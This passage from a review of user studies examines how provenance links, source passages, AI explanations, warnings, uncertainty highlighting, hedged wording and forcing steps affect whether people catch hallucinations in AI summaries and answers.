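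The study recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council. Their median age was 60. One did not finish, leaving 20 for the analysis. Each person answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 hallucinations. They had provenance links for two questions, and only the summary and note side by side for the other two. They then answered four similar questions about summaries that experts had verified.

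| | With provenance links | Summary and note side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with hallucinations | 70% | 12.5% |
| Average time, summaries with hallucinations | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 90% | 75% |

The links made people faster and far more accurate when the summary was wrong. The difference for verified summaries could be due to chance. People's confidence in their answers did not reliably differ between the two displays, so a survey of confidence would not have shown the benefit.

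The percentages for summaries with hallucinations come from 28 of 40 answers and 5 of 40 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 55% to 82% and about 5% to 26%. The real uncertainty is greater because each person gave two answers with each display and everyone saw the same few notes. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Links may not help as much elsewhere. Kambhamettu and colleagues designed tricky questions that required people to notice and resolve a disagreement between the summary and the note. Each question also directed people to the detail that mattered, whereas the manager reading the lease summary has no reason to single out the date.

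The scores don't measure how often people caught the errors either, because each question had five options and people had to select every correct one and no others. Someone who noticed the hallucination but missed a correct option was marked wrong. The 75% score for verified summaries shows that some questions were difficult even without an error.

Still, 12.5% is very low for people who had the source in front of them. A typical note was about 300 words, only twice as long as its summary. Putting the two side by side was evidently not enough to make people compare them. Finding the source of a claim in a thread of 23 emails would take longer, so links could save more time, but the software would also have more chances to link to the wrong passage.

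### Reading one's own notes with links

In the last five to ten minutes of each session, participants used the links to read one of their own medical notes. Six people started with the summary and used links to look up details, and three of them followed every link. Five started with the note and used the links to understand difficult passages. Only two used the links in both directions, mostly to check that the summary was accurate. One participant found an error in the original note.

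Twenty of the 21 people said they would use the links to read their notes in future. The researchers planted no errors in this part and did not count the errors people caught, so it gives no catch rate for personal material. The result suggests that people open a source for reasons other than suspicion. A patient who follows a link to find out what a term means may come across a contradiction. But Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that easy links could discourage people from reading the whole note, and someone who reads only the linked passages will not see what the summary left out.

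### Passages compared with an AI explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of evidence by asking 162 people in the United States to judge AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. For each article, the answers covered five points, such as where the research took place and what it found. The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible false ones and showed people a mix in which 30% were wrong on average.

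Each person saw one kind of evidence. The first group had the full article as a PDF. The second had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model. The second and third groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
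| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False alarm rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (calculated) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Criterion, c (calculated) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

Accuracy and confidence did not reliably differ between the groups. But people with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were correct, and Irons and colleagues found that they were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either of the other groups. Comparing only accuracy and speed would therefore make the explanation look like a better replacement for the article than it is.

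The last four rows are calculations from the published averages, and they assume that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. At that prevalence, the formula for accuracy and the matching one for acceptance are

accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − false alarm rate) + 0.3 × catch rate

acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − false alarm rate) + 0.3 × (1 − catch rate)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the false alarms and leaves

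catch rate = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6.

The explanation group caught about 41% of errors, calculated as (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. People with passages caught roughly twice as many but also rejected about one correct answer in six.

Signal detection formulas give a d′ between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, so the groups were about equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones. They differed mainly in their criterion, and people with an explanation needed much more evidence before they rejected an answer. The d′ for this group is imprecise because its false alarm rate is low. If the rate were 1% instead of 2%, d′ would be about 2.1, and at 3% it would be about 1.6.

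Being reluctant to reject answers can be sensible when errors are rare. Suppose the same rates held for 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong. People with passages would catch 32 errors and raise about 152 false alarms, while people with an explanation would catch 16 and raise about 19. If misses and false alarms were equally harmful, the explanation would be the better aid. But for a lease deadline, a false alarm means checking the thread again, while a miss could cost £5,000, so the passages would be better despite the extra false alarms.

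The explanations in this study were also one-sided. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Some of the explanations included objections to wrong answers anyway, and the researchers left those in. Prompting the model to look for mistakes might have raised the catch rate. However, users of a commercial product rarely know whether its maker prompted the model to check an answer or justify it.

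People shown explanations also rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people shown the full article and 4.3 among those shown passages. They trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. The explanations seem to have made the answers look more trustworthy, which a product team could easily mistake for success.

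### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An earlier experiment separated the cases where an explanation was right from those where it was wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to judge. GPT-3.5 used ten Wikipedia passages about each claim to explain whether it was true, and was right about 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

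| What people saw with the claim | Claims the AI explained correctly | Claims the AI explained wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two AI explanations, one for each side | 73% | 56% |

People were about equally accurate overall with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), but they took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with an explanation. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than if they had seen neither. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they accepted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

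Adding the passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but people lost some of the benefit of correct explanations because the model could often argue well for the wrong side.

GPT-3.5 is very old, and a current model would explain fewer claims wrongly. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, they would judge more claims correctly with explanations than with passages whenever the AI was right about more than 70% of the claims. But explanations would still mislead people about the claims the AI got wrong, perhaps more often than before. Of the people who resisted a wrong explanation in Si and colleagues' study, 41% did so because it contradicted itself, and a better model would probably contradict itself less often.

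A newer experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found less harm. In it, 208 people saw eight claims with an AI's verdict on each, and half of the verdicts were wrong. They chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

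People followed wrong verdicts 39% of the time with the explanation of the verdict, 32% with the explanation of uncertainty and 36% with neither. These differences could be due to chance. The explanations quoted parts of the evidence, and some people said that comparing the explanation with the evidence helped them spot faulty reasoning. In the CSIRO study, people with an explanation had nothing to compare it with. An explanation that points to evidence the reader can open is therefore probably safer than one that replaces the evidence, but Si and colleagues found that having both does not always protect people.

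Even in the newer study, people accepted over a third of the wrong verdicts when the evidence was one click away. They also chose more research for 27% of the correct verdicts. People can choose more research without recognising an error, so they probably caught fewer than the 64% of wrong verdicts they declined to use.

### Answers that draw on several passages

Irons and colleagues divided answers into simple ones, such as a location, and complex ones, such as a list of threats or a summary of the main finding. The kind of evidence made no reliable difference to accuracy on simple answers. On complex answers, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than people given an explanation. They were also more accurate than people given passages, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

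The researchers did this analysis after the fact, so it needs repeating. A plausible reason for the result is that three paragraphs may not contain everything a complex answer depends on. People shown passages accepted fewer complex answers than people shown the article, perhaps because they rejected what they could not confirm. If so, missing evidence would lead people to reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones.

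A simple label such as "supported" also hides how much interpretation an answer involves. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, give the example of an assistant answering questions about a company report. It can copy the revenue figure from one sentence, but to answer whether the company is doing well, it must decide what counts as doing well and combine several sentences. They propose interfaces that label statements as quotations, paraphrases or inferences, so readers know which ones need closer checking. Nobody has yet tested whether such labels help readers catch more errors.

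Software can also show evidence on both sides of a claim. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that splits a sentence into claims and lists excerpts that support or contradict each one. Fifteen students with experience of academic papers spent ten minutes examining a claim with this display and ten minutes on another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. An independent grader who did not know which tool they had used rated their rewritten claims as more accurate and more faithful to the evidence when they had used the display.

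This could help with the lease summary, because a search for contradictions might find the seventeenth email. But the students knew they had to examine one claim closely, and they opened excerpts in the source a median of 20 times, which few people will do for an email. The prototype was also too slow for a commercial search product, and if a classifier missed the contradicting email, the manager would be left with a list of excerpts that seemed to support 12 June.

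### Showing what a summary left out

Provenance links start from a phrase in the summary, so they cannot lead directly to something the summary omits, though a reader who follows one may still come across the omitted material by chance. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) describes search answers that misled a reader by leaving out context. When the reader followed a link to a highlighted passage, the missing context was nearby. The reader could easily have missed it if it had been elsewhere on the page.

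Designers can also make the source show which passages the summary covers. In the software for medical notes, holding down a key highlights those passages, and anything left unhighlighted is missing from the summary. With the same feature, the manager in the lease example could skim the unhighlighted parts of the thread and perhaps recognise the insurance condition. But if the summary covers only six of 40 facts, most of the thread will be unhighlighted, and the manager will still have a lot to skim.

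Comparing two summaries gives the reader a shorter list of facts to check. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a display that breaks two AI summaries of the same testimony into facts, cites the testimony for each fact, and highlights the facts that appear in only one summary. The display does not show facts that both summaries omit, which is a serious gap if the same model wrote both and tends to overlook the same things.

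*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of showing users what an AI answer omits, and its results are discouraging. Its tool lists unsupported claims in an AI answer and claims in the source papers that the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers used it for one editing task and ordinary citations for another. They trusted the AI significantly less after using the tool, but they did not change its text significantly more. They valued the detail but found it cluttered the screen, and they had limited time.

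The researchers measured how much text people changed. As the edits to clinicians' drafts showed, this is a poor guide to how many errors people caught, since someone can add a crucial missing condition in five words. The study therefore does not establish whether the tool helped people find omissions, but it shows that people can become warier of a text and still use it with few changes.

A shorter list might work better. For the lease, the assistant could show the five most important facts it left out. A model that left the insurance condition out of the summary may also rank it too low to make the list, but the list at least gives the condition a second chance to appear. A team could measure how often the list includes important omitted facts by testing the tool on threads where people have already marked the important facts.

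### Whether readers open the source

The catch rates calculated from the CSIRO study apply only to people who looked at the evidence. Irons and colleagues discarded a person's judgements on an article if they never opened the PDF, or opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced anyone who did this for two or more articles. This was reasonable for comparing kinds of evidence, but it excluded the most common reason people miss errors in everyday use, which is not opening the evidence. If someone opened the passages for one summary in ten, and caught 81% of the errors in those and none in the rest, their overall catch rate would be about 8%.

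People are more likely to open sources that appear in the same window as the claim. According to Warren and colleagues, only 10% to 28% of people in earlier experiments clicked on links to outside sources. In their own study, which showed the documents in the same window, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. Part of the increase must come from the task, since participants had to decide whether to rely on the AI.

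Written explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. In the group with only a verdict and a percentage, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with written explanations. Some of those who didn't open them all may have learned enough from the explanation, but they could not have known whether it represented the documents fairly.

Unopened links could even make users less likely to catch errors. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which sources beside an AI answer made people more confident and appeared to make the answer more credible. Readers may take a citation as a sign that someone has checked the claim.

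Showing the passage automatically would remove the click, but a summary with a paragraph of evidence under every sentence would save little time. A designer could show passages only for details where a mistake would be serious, such as deadlines and sums of money. For the lease, the assistant could put the thread's latest sentence about the deadline directly under the date in the summary. The manager would then see "5 June" below "12 June" without first having to suspect an error.

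## Warnings, highlighting and hedged wording

Putting evidence beside every claim takes up space, so many products only tell readers how far to trust an answer. The least specific signal is a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes. Software can also highlight doubtful phrases, and the assistant can word an answer more or less firmly. Any of these signals could help readers catch a larger share of errors just by making them reject more of everything, so it matters whether they also reject more correct claims.

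### General warnings

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested a warning modelled on ChatGPT's own. They showed 419 US adults 18 answers to general-knowledge questions, of which six were accurate, six contained a minor hallucination and six contained a major one. For half the participants, every answer carried the warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. All participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

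| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor hallucinations detected | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucinations detected | 48% | 57% |
| Average rating of accurate answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating of major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning raised the catch rate by 6 to 9 percentage points without lowering the ratings of accurate answers. People who saw it therefore seem to have become slightly better at telling false answers from true ones, rather than more doubtful of all answers. They may have thought harder about what they already knew.

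The study's conditions made the warning more likely to help. Two thirds of the answers were false, and participants had to judge every one. Many of the hallucinations were also easy to doubt. One minor hallucination began with "Surprisingly" and said that the sun looks pale violet from space. A warning can prompt a reader to question that claim, but it gives a manager no reason to question a plausible lease deadline.

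Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer before they rated it. Those who saw the warning disliked more of the hallucinations than those who didn't, but liked and shared them about as often.

A later trial seems to contradict this result. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested 186 medical students on three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% of the time with one.

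Despite its title, the trial provides little evidence on whether warnings help people catch errors. The researchers designed each case to fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice was not clearly wrong and students who resisted it had not caught an error. Few students followed the advice even without a warning, which left little room for the warning to reduce reliance. The estimate is also imprecise, since its 95% interval is compatible with the warning lowering the rate of diagnosis changes to roughly 8% or raising it to roughly 32%.

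The two experiments are therefore compatible. Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge facts that most had no firm view on, while the medical students had already committed to an answer and were defending it.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) included both good and bad advice, so their results show whether a warning makes people reject the bad advice in particular. They had 400 people answer difficult logic questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. They tested a disclaimer and two other changes to the advice, and all three tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. The disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad on the logic questions but not on the jar estimates, possibly because people can recheck a logical argument but can only guess again at the number of jellybeans.

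Medical disclaimers have had inconsistent effects too. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, seven of which included a disclaimer. The disclaimer was associated with greater willingness to seek a second opinion in some exchanges but not in others. The researchers did not vary the disclaimers independently of the advice, so other differences between the exchanges could have hidden a real effect or created a false one.

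### Seeing the same warning every day

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when people see a warning every day. Nahar and colleagues' participants typically finished in 16 minutes, and the medical students saw three cases.

The warning's effect will probably fade with use. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the warning was relevant to two answers out of three, but if 4% of a product's summaries are wrong, the same notice appears beside 24 correct summaries for every wrong one. People searching for rare targets reported fewer of them once they had learned from feedback that most displays had no target, and readers may learn to disregard a warning in the same way. Readers also seldom find out about the errors they miss, so they are seldom reminded why the warning is there.

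A warning about particular weaknesses may stay effective for longer because it applies to fewer outputs. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which reading about where an AI system tended to fail helped people spot its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. To use such warnings, the makers of an email assistant would first have to find out where it fails. If its summaries sometimes miss late changes to a deadline, they could show a warning about this only on long threads that contain dates.

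### How software chooses what to highlight

Highlighting is more specific than a warning because it marks a particular phrase. The software must estimate which phrases are likely to be wrong, and there are three common methods for doing this.

The simplest way to choose what to highlight uses the model's own probabilities. A language model writes in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a model summarizing a lease gave "12" a probability of 45% and "5" 40% when it wrote the deadline, software that marks anything under 50% would highlight the date. But a low probability can also mean that two wordings are equally good, such as "due" and "needed", and a model can assign a high probability to a false detail.

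Another method has the model write the summary several times and marks the details that differ. If seven versions give the date as 12 June and three give 5 June, the date is doubtful. This works badly when the model makes the same mistake every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a tool that estimates uncertainty from a model's internal activity, warns that versions disagree least on these confident hallucinations.

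Developers can also give the summary and the source to a second model, which marks any statement it finds no support for. Like provenance links, this check can miss a wrong date when an outdated email supports it.

None of the three methods can highlight an omission, because they mark only words that are in the summary.

### Coloured numbers in search answers

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging test of highlighting. Participants compared pairs of cars and chose the one with more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either a traditional search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5. For the final pair, the AI tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, a much smaller figure. Only 47% of its users chose the right car,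 compared with 93% of search engine users, but the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

The second experiment asked 120 people to compare three pairs of cars using an AI search tool. One group saw plain text. Another saw red highlighting on measurements the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw green highlighting on the other measurements. On the last pair, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% with red highlighting and 58% with red and green.

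People's further searches show how the colours helped. The researchers counted how many of the participants who began by asking the tool for the whole comparison went on to run another meaningful search.

| | After a correct answer (second pair) | After the difficult question (third pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Either kind of highlighting | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

With highlighting, about 21% of people searched again after a correct answer and 48% did on the difficult pair, compared with 11% in both cases with plain text. The colours therefore caused some unnecessary checking but much more of the useful kind. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), reports the extra effort involved. On the last pair, people averaged 3.0 searches with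 red highlighting and 3.6 with both colours, compared with 2.2 with plain text.

The experiment made highlighting look better than it would in most products. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for everything except the first search on the last pair of cars, so red marks appeared mainly where the answer was likely to be wrong, and a second search usually corrected the error. Even so, over 40% of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong car.

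### Highlighting that did not help

Other experiments have found smaller or worse effects. In Bo and colleagues' comparison, highlighting uncertain words changed people's reliance less than the other two methods did, and it lowered their opinion of the advice. Readers could also easily take a highlighted word to mean that the whole statement is doubtful, when it means only that the model gave that word a low probability.

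*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on how finely to mark uncertainty, found that marking individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer did not increase agreement, but it led people to open fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

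These results make sense if readers draw conclusions from unmarked text. Highlighting a few words can make the rest of an answer look verified. Spatharioti and colleagues avoided much of this problem because they highlighted the few numbers the decision depended on.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested a different use of highlighting. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 gave a verdict on each example and was correct 80% of the time. It sometimes also explained its reasoning in writing, highlighted the parts of the praise it judged to be good, or did both. The table combines the two groups' published averages.

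| What people saw | Wrong verdicts rejected | Correct verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29% | 17% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 23% | 14% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 28% | 15% |
| Verdict, reasoning and highlighting | 22% | 12% |

Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, but it also made people reject fewer correct verdicts. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates, is about 0.4 in every row, so the reasoning mostly made people more willing to accept whatever the AI concluded. Highlighting had no significant effect on either rate, but people took around 12 seconds per example with it, compared with six with the verdict alone.

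This study is sometimes relevant to products that highlight evidence, but it doesn't test whether marking doubtful text helps users catch errors. The highlighting showed which parts of the praise GPT-4 rated favorably and didn't indicate that GPT-4's verdict might be wrong.

### Errors that the highlighter misses

How well highlighting works depends heavily on what readers do with unmarked text. Suppose 40 of 1,000 sentences are wrong, and a highlighter marks 70% of the wrong sentences and 10% of the correct ones. It marks 28 wrong sentences and 96 correct ones, so 23% of the 124 highlighted sentences are wrong. Of the 876 unmarked sentences, 12 (1.4%) are wrong.

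Suppose readers catch 30% of errors without highlighting. Suppose also that, with highlighting, they catch 80% of the errors in the marked sentences they check, but only 10% of the errors in unmarked text if they come to trust it.

| What readers do | Marked errors caught, of 28 | Unmarked errors caught, of 12 | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read without highlighting | 8.4 | 3.6 | 30% |
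| Check every mark and read the rest as before | 22.4 | 3.6 | 65% |
| Check every mark and trust the rest | 22.4 | 1.2 | 59% |
| Check half the marks and trust the rest | 11.2 | 1.2 | 31% |

Readers who check every marked sentence catch about twice as many errors as they would without the marks, even if they become careless about unmarked sentences. The benefit almost disappears if they check only half the marked sentences, as they plausibly might when three in four of those are correct.

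Checking only the 124 marked sentences would also take less time per error found. At 15 seconds a sentence, it would take 83 seconds per error, compared with about eight minutes for checking all 1,000.

Readers have good reason to be less careful with unmarked text. If accepting a wrong sentence is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best threshold for rejecting a sentence, β*, is 24 when 4% of sentences are wrong. In this example, 864 of the unmarked sentences are correct and 12 are wrong, so the threshold for them rises to 864 ÷ 12, or 72. Even a perfectly rational reader would therefore find those 12 errors harder to catch, and they are probably the confident, plausible ones that the reader would have had most trouble with anyway.

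The danger is greatest when an unmarked error does serious harm. *SpanUQ* recommends that interfaces avoid any design that makes unmarked text look verified. Green highlighting comes close to this. It did no measurable harm in Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, but nearly all the figures marked green there were correct.

### Hedges in the assistant's own words

An assistant can express doubt in the answer itself, and people respond strongly to the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on how it was introduced.

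| Wording | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Small changes in wording can have a large effect. The results for "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ by 32 percentage points, although the phrases mean nearly the same thing. The published percentages all differ by multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses to each phrase, so some of that gap could be chance. The wording is also useful to readers only if firmer answers are more often right.

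Microsoft's design guidance suggests hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to reduce overreliance, and cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong. For one of these three groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but". The third saw no hedges. Everyone could open the linked sources or search the web.

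People who saw first-person hedges answered 73% of the questions correctly, while people who saw no hedges answered 64% correctly. Accuracy was 68% with impersonal hedges, but the difference from no hedges could be due to chance. A further analysis looked at right and wrong AI answers separately. Its results convert directly into catch rates and false alarm rates because each question had only two possible answers.

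| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 44% | 8% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 52% | 11% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 33% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 48% | 17% |

Hedges made people more likely to doubt both wrong and right answers, but did not help them tell the two apart. In the first-person group, d′, which measures that ability, was about 1.3 with or without a hedge. In the impersonal group, it fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 when answers were hedged. The lack of improvement is expected because Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a firm one.

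Greater caution improved accuracy because half the answers were wrong. It would be less useful with a product that made fewer errors. If 40 of 1,000 answers were wrong and readers responded to impersonal hedges at the rates in the table, hedging every answer would lead them to reject about six more errors but also about 112 more correct answers.

People still often relied on wrong answers when those answers were hedged. People without AI correctly answered 65% of the questions that the AI got wrong, more than any group that saw its answers. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid them.

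In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, people generally thought the medical chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. They disagreed that the advice was accurate in 58% of responses to the five inaccurate exchanges and 14% of responses to the ten accurate ones. The wording varied along with the medical problem and the advice, so the survey can't isolate the effect of wording. But it suggests that people may not notice a hedge when the rest of the answer is fluent and detailed, whereas "I'm not sure" at the start of a one-line answer is hard to miss.

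### The objection that readers will ignore hedges

If an assistant hedges every claim, readers will learn that its hedges don't indicate which claims are doubtful. Putting "this may be inaccurate" on every summary is a general warning, and its effect would probably fade in the same way.

Hedges should appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The ratio of those two rates measures how informative a signal is. The hypothetical highlighter marks 70% of errors and 10% of correct sentences, a ratio of 7, so a highlighted sentence has a 23% chance of being wrong, up from 4% for sentences overall. Hedging every answer gives a ratio of 1 and leaves the chance at 4%. The random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment also had a ratio of 1, because the chance of an error was 50% with or without them.

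There is some evidence that hedged wording helps more when it matches the model's confidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which the wording of a model's explanations reflected its internal confidence. People became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which random hedges would not achieve, and the gap between their confidence and the model's accuracy narrowed.

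Hedged wording depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. If a model is as confident about a wrong date as it is about a correct name, it will state both firmly, and readers who have learned to rely on its hedges will be less likely to question the date. A team should measure how often hedged and unhedged answers are wrong before it releases the wording, and again whenever the model changes. Microsoft also cautions in its guidance that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and asks designers to test them with the system's actual users.

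### Saying exactly what to check

A specific warning can be useful even when the model's confidence is not. For example, an assistant could say that it was unable to open the floor plan attached to a thread about a lease. The software can record whether the file opened, so this warning need not rely on probabilities. It also helps readers notice an error they would otherwise struggle to catch, where the assistant plausibly describes a typical office instead of the one in the plan.

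Blanchard and colleagues report that people used an AI's answers differently when told explicitly that no source data existed. They cite a study by Kaate and colleagues in which people questioned AI-generated customer profiles that lacked the information to answer. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that a company's assistant would produce such statements by itself, so a developer may have to build them in.

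Summaries could also be required to quote their sources exactly, though none of the experiments above tested this. If a summary must quote the sentence that sets the deadline, software can confirm that those words appear in the thread, which rules out an invented date. The quoted date could still be outdated, and a word-for-word quotation from the agent's first email might make 12 June more convincing. Labelling the quotation with the sender and "email 1 of 23" would at least suggest that the deadline could have changed since.

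The assistant could also name the one item most worth checking. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) tested a similar idea with 18 people, using a tool that turns the uncertain parts of a long answer into a ranked list, with context and possible actions for each. Compared with using confidence cues alone, people using the list checked answers more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. A larger study would need to establish whether the list also helps people miss fewer errors.

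For the lease, a useful warning would be "The thread gives two dates for signing, 12 June and 5 June." The software could produce it by comparing dates in the emails, so it would appear even if the model assigned high confidence to the wrong date. The manager would know what to check without first having to suspect an error.

A line flagging a conflict would have to be rare to keep readers' attention. For example, an assistant might flag 62 of the 1,250 summaries a reader gets in a year, including 20 of the 50 that are seriously wrong. Checking the flags at 15 seconds each would take the reader about 16 minutes a year. About one in three flags would be on a seriously wrong summary, and the other 30 wrong summaries would have no flag.

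## Making the reader check before accepting

Readers can ignore a warning or a highlighted phrase as easily as they can ignore a link. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step in an interface that makes people think or act before they accept an output. Doctors already used such steps, including checklists and compulsory pauses before a diagnosis. In an email assistant, the manager might have to answer a question about the lease deadline before saving it as a reminder.

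### Waiting, asking and deciding first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing steps on 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one.

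In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the three forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
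| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing steps reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three steps did not differ reliably, so the experiment can't show which is best. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

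The forcing steps did not make people more accurate overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. This gap is a rough estimate and may be due to chance, but when errors are rare, even a small loss on correct suggestions can outweigh the gain on wrong ones. If 40 of 1,000 suggestions were wrong, the same rates would give about 8 more correct choices on those 40 and about 48 fewer on the other 960.

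People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people like the most protective designs least. They base this mainly on the finding that people who gave the system lower ratings did better when it was wrong. But noticing the system's errors could have led those people to rate it lower.

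The researchers also compared people who scored high and low on need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps helped both groups doubt it, raising correct ingredient choices from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Only the high group improved reliably on the full task of finding the best answer, from 2% to 11%. That group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

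Two of these steps don't work well for email summaries. A manager who has just returned from leave can't decide what the deadline is before seeing the summary. A 30-second wait on each of 1,250 summaries would add up to more than ten hours a year.

### Writing or reading first

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues tested forcing steps on a task closer to checking a summary in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2025). They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer colleagues' questions about topics like leave and travel. Participants had a company document of about 550 words and an AI draft. In four of the eight tasks, the draft contained a hallucination.

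Each participant had one of three kinds of step, which appeared in half of the tasks. Some wrote their own answer before seeing the draft, and some read the document before seeing the question. For the rest, the software coloured the sentences in the document that most resembled the draft. This third step required no action from the reader, and one participant complained that the software almost never coloured the passage with the answer.

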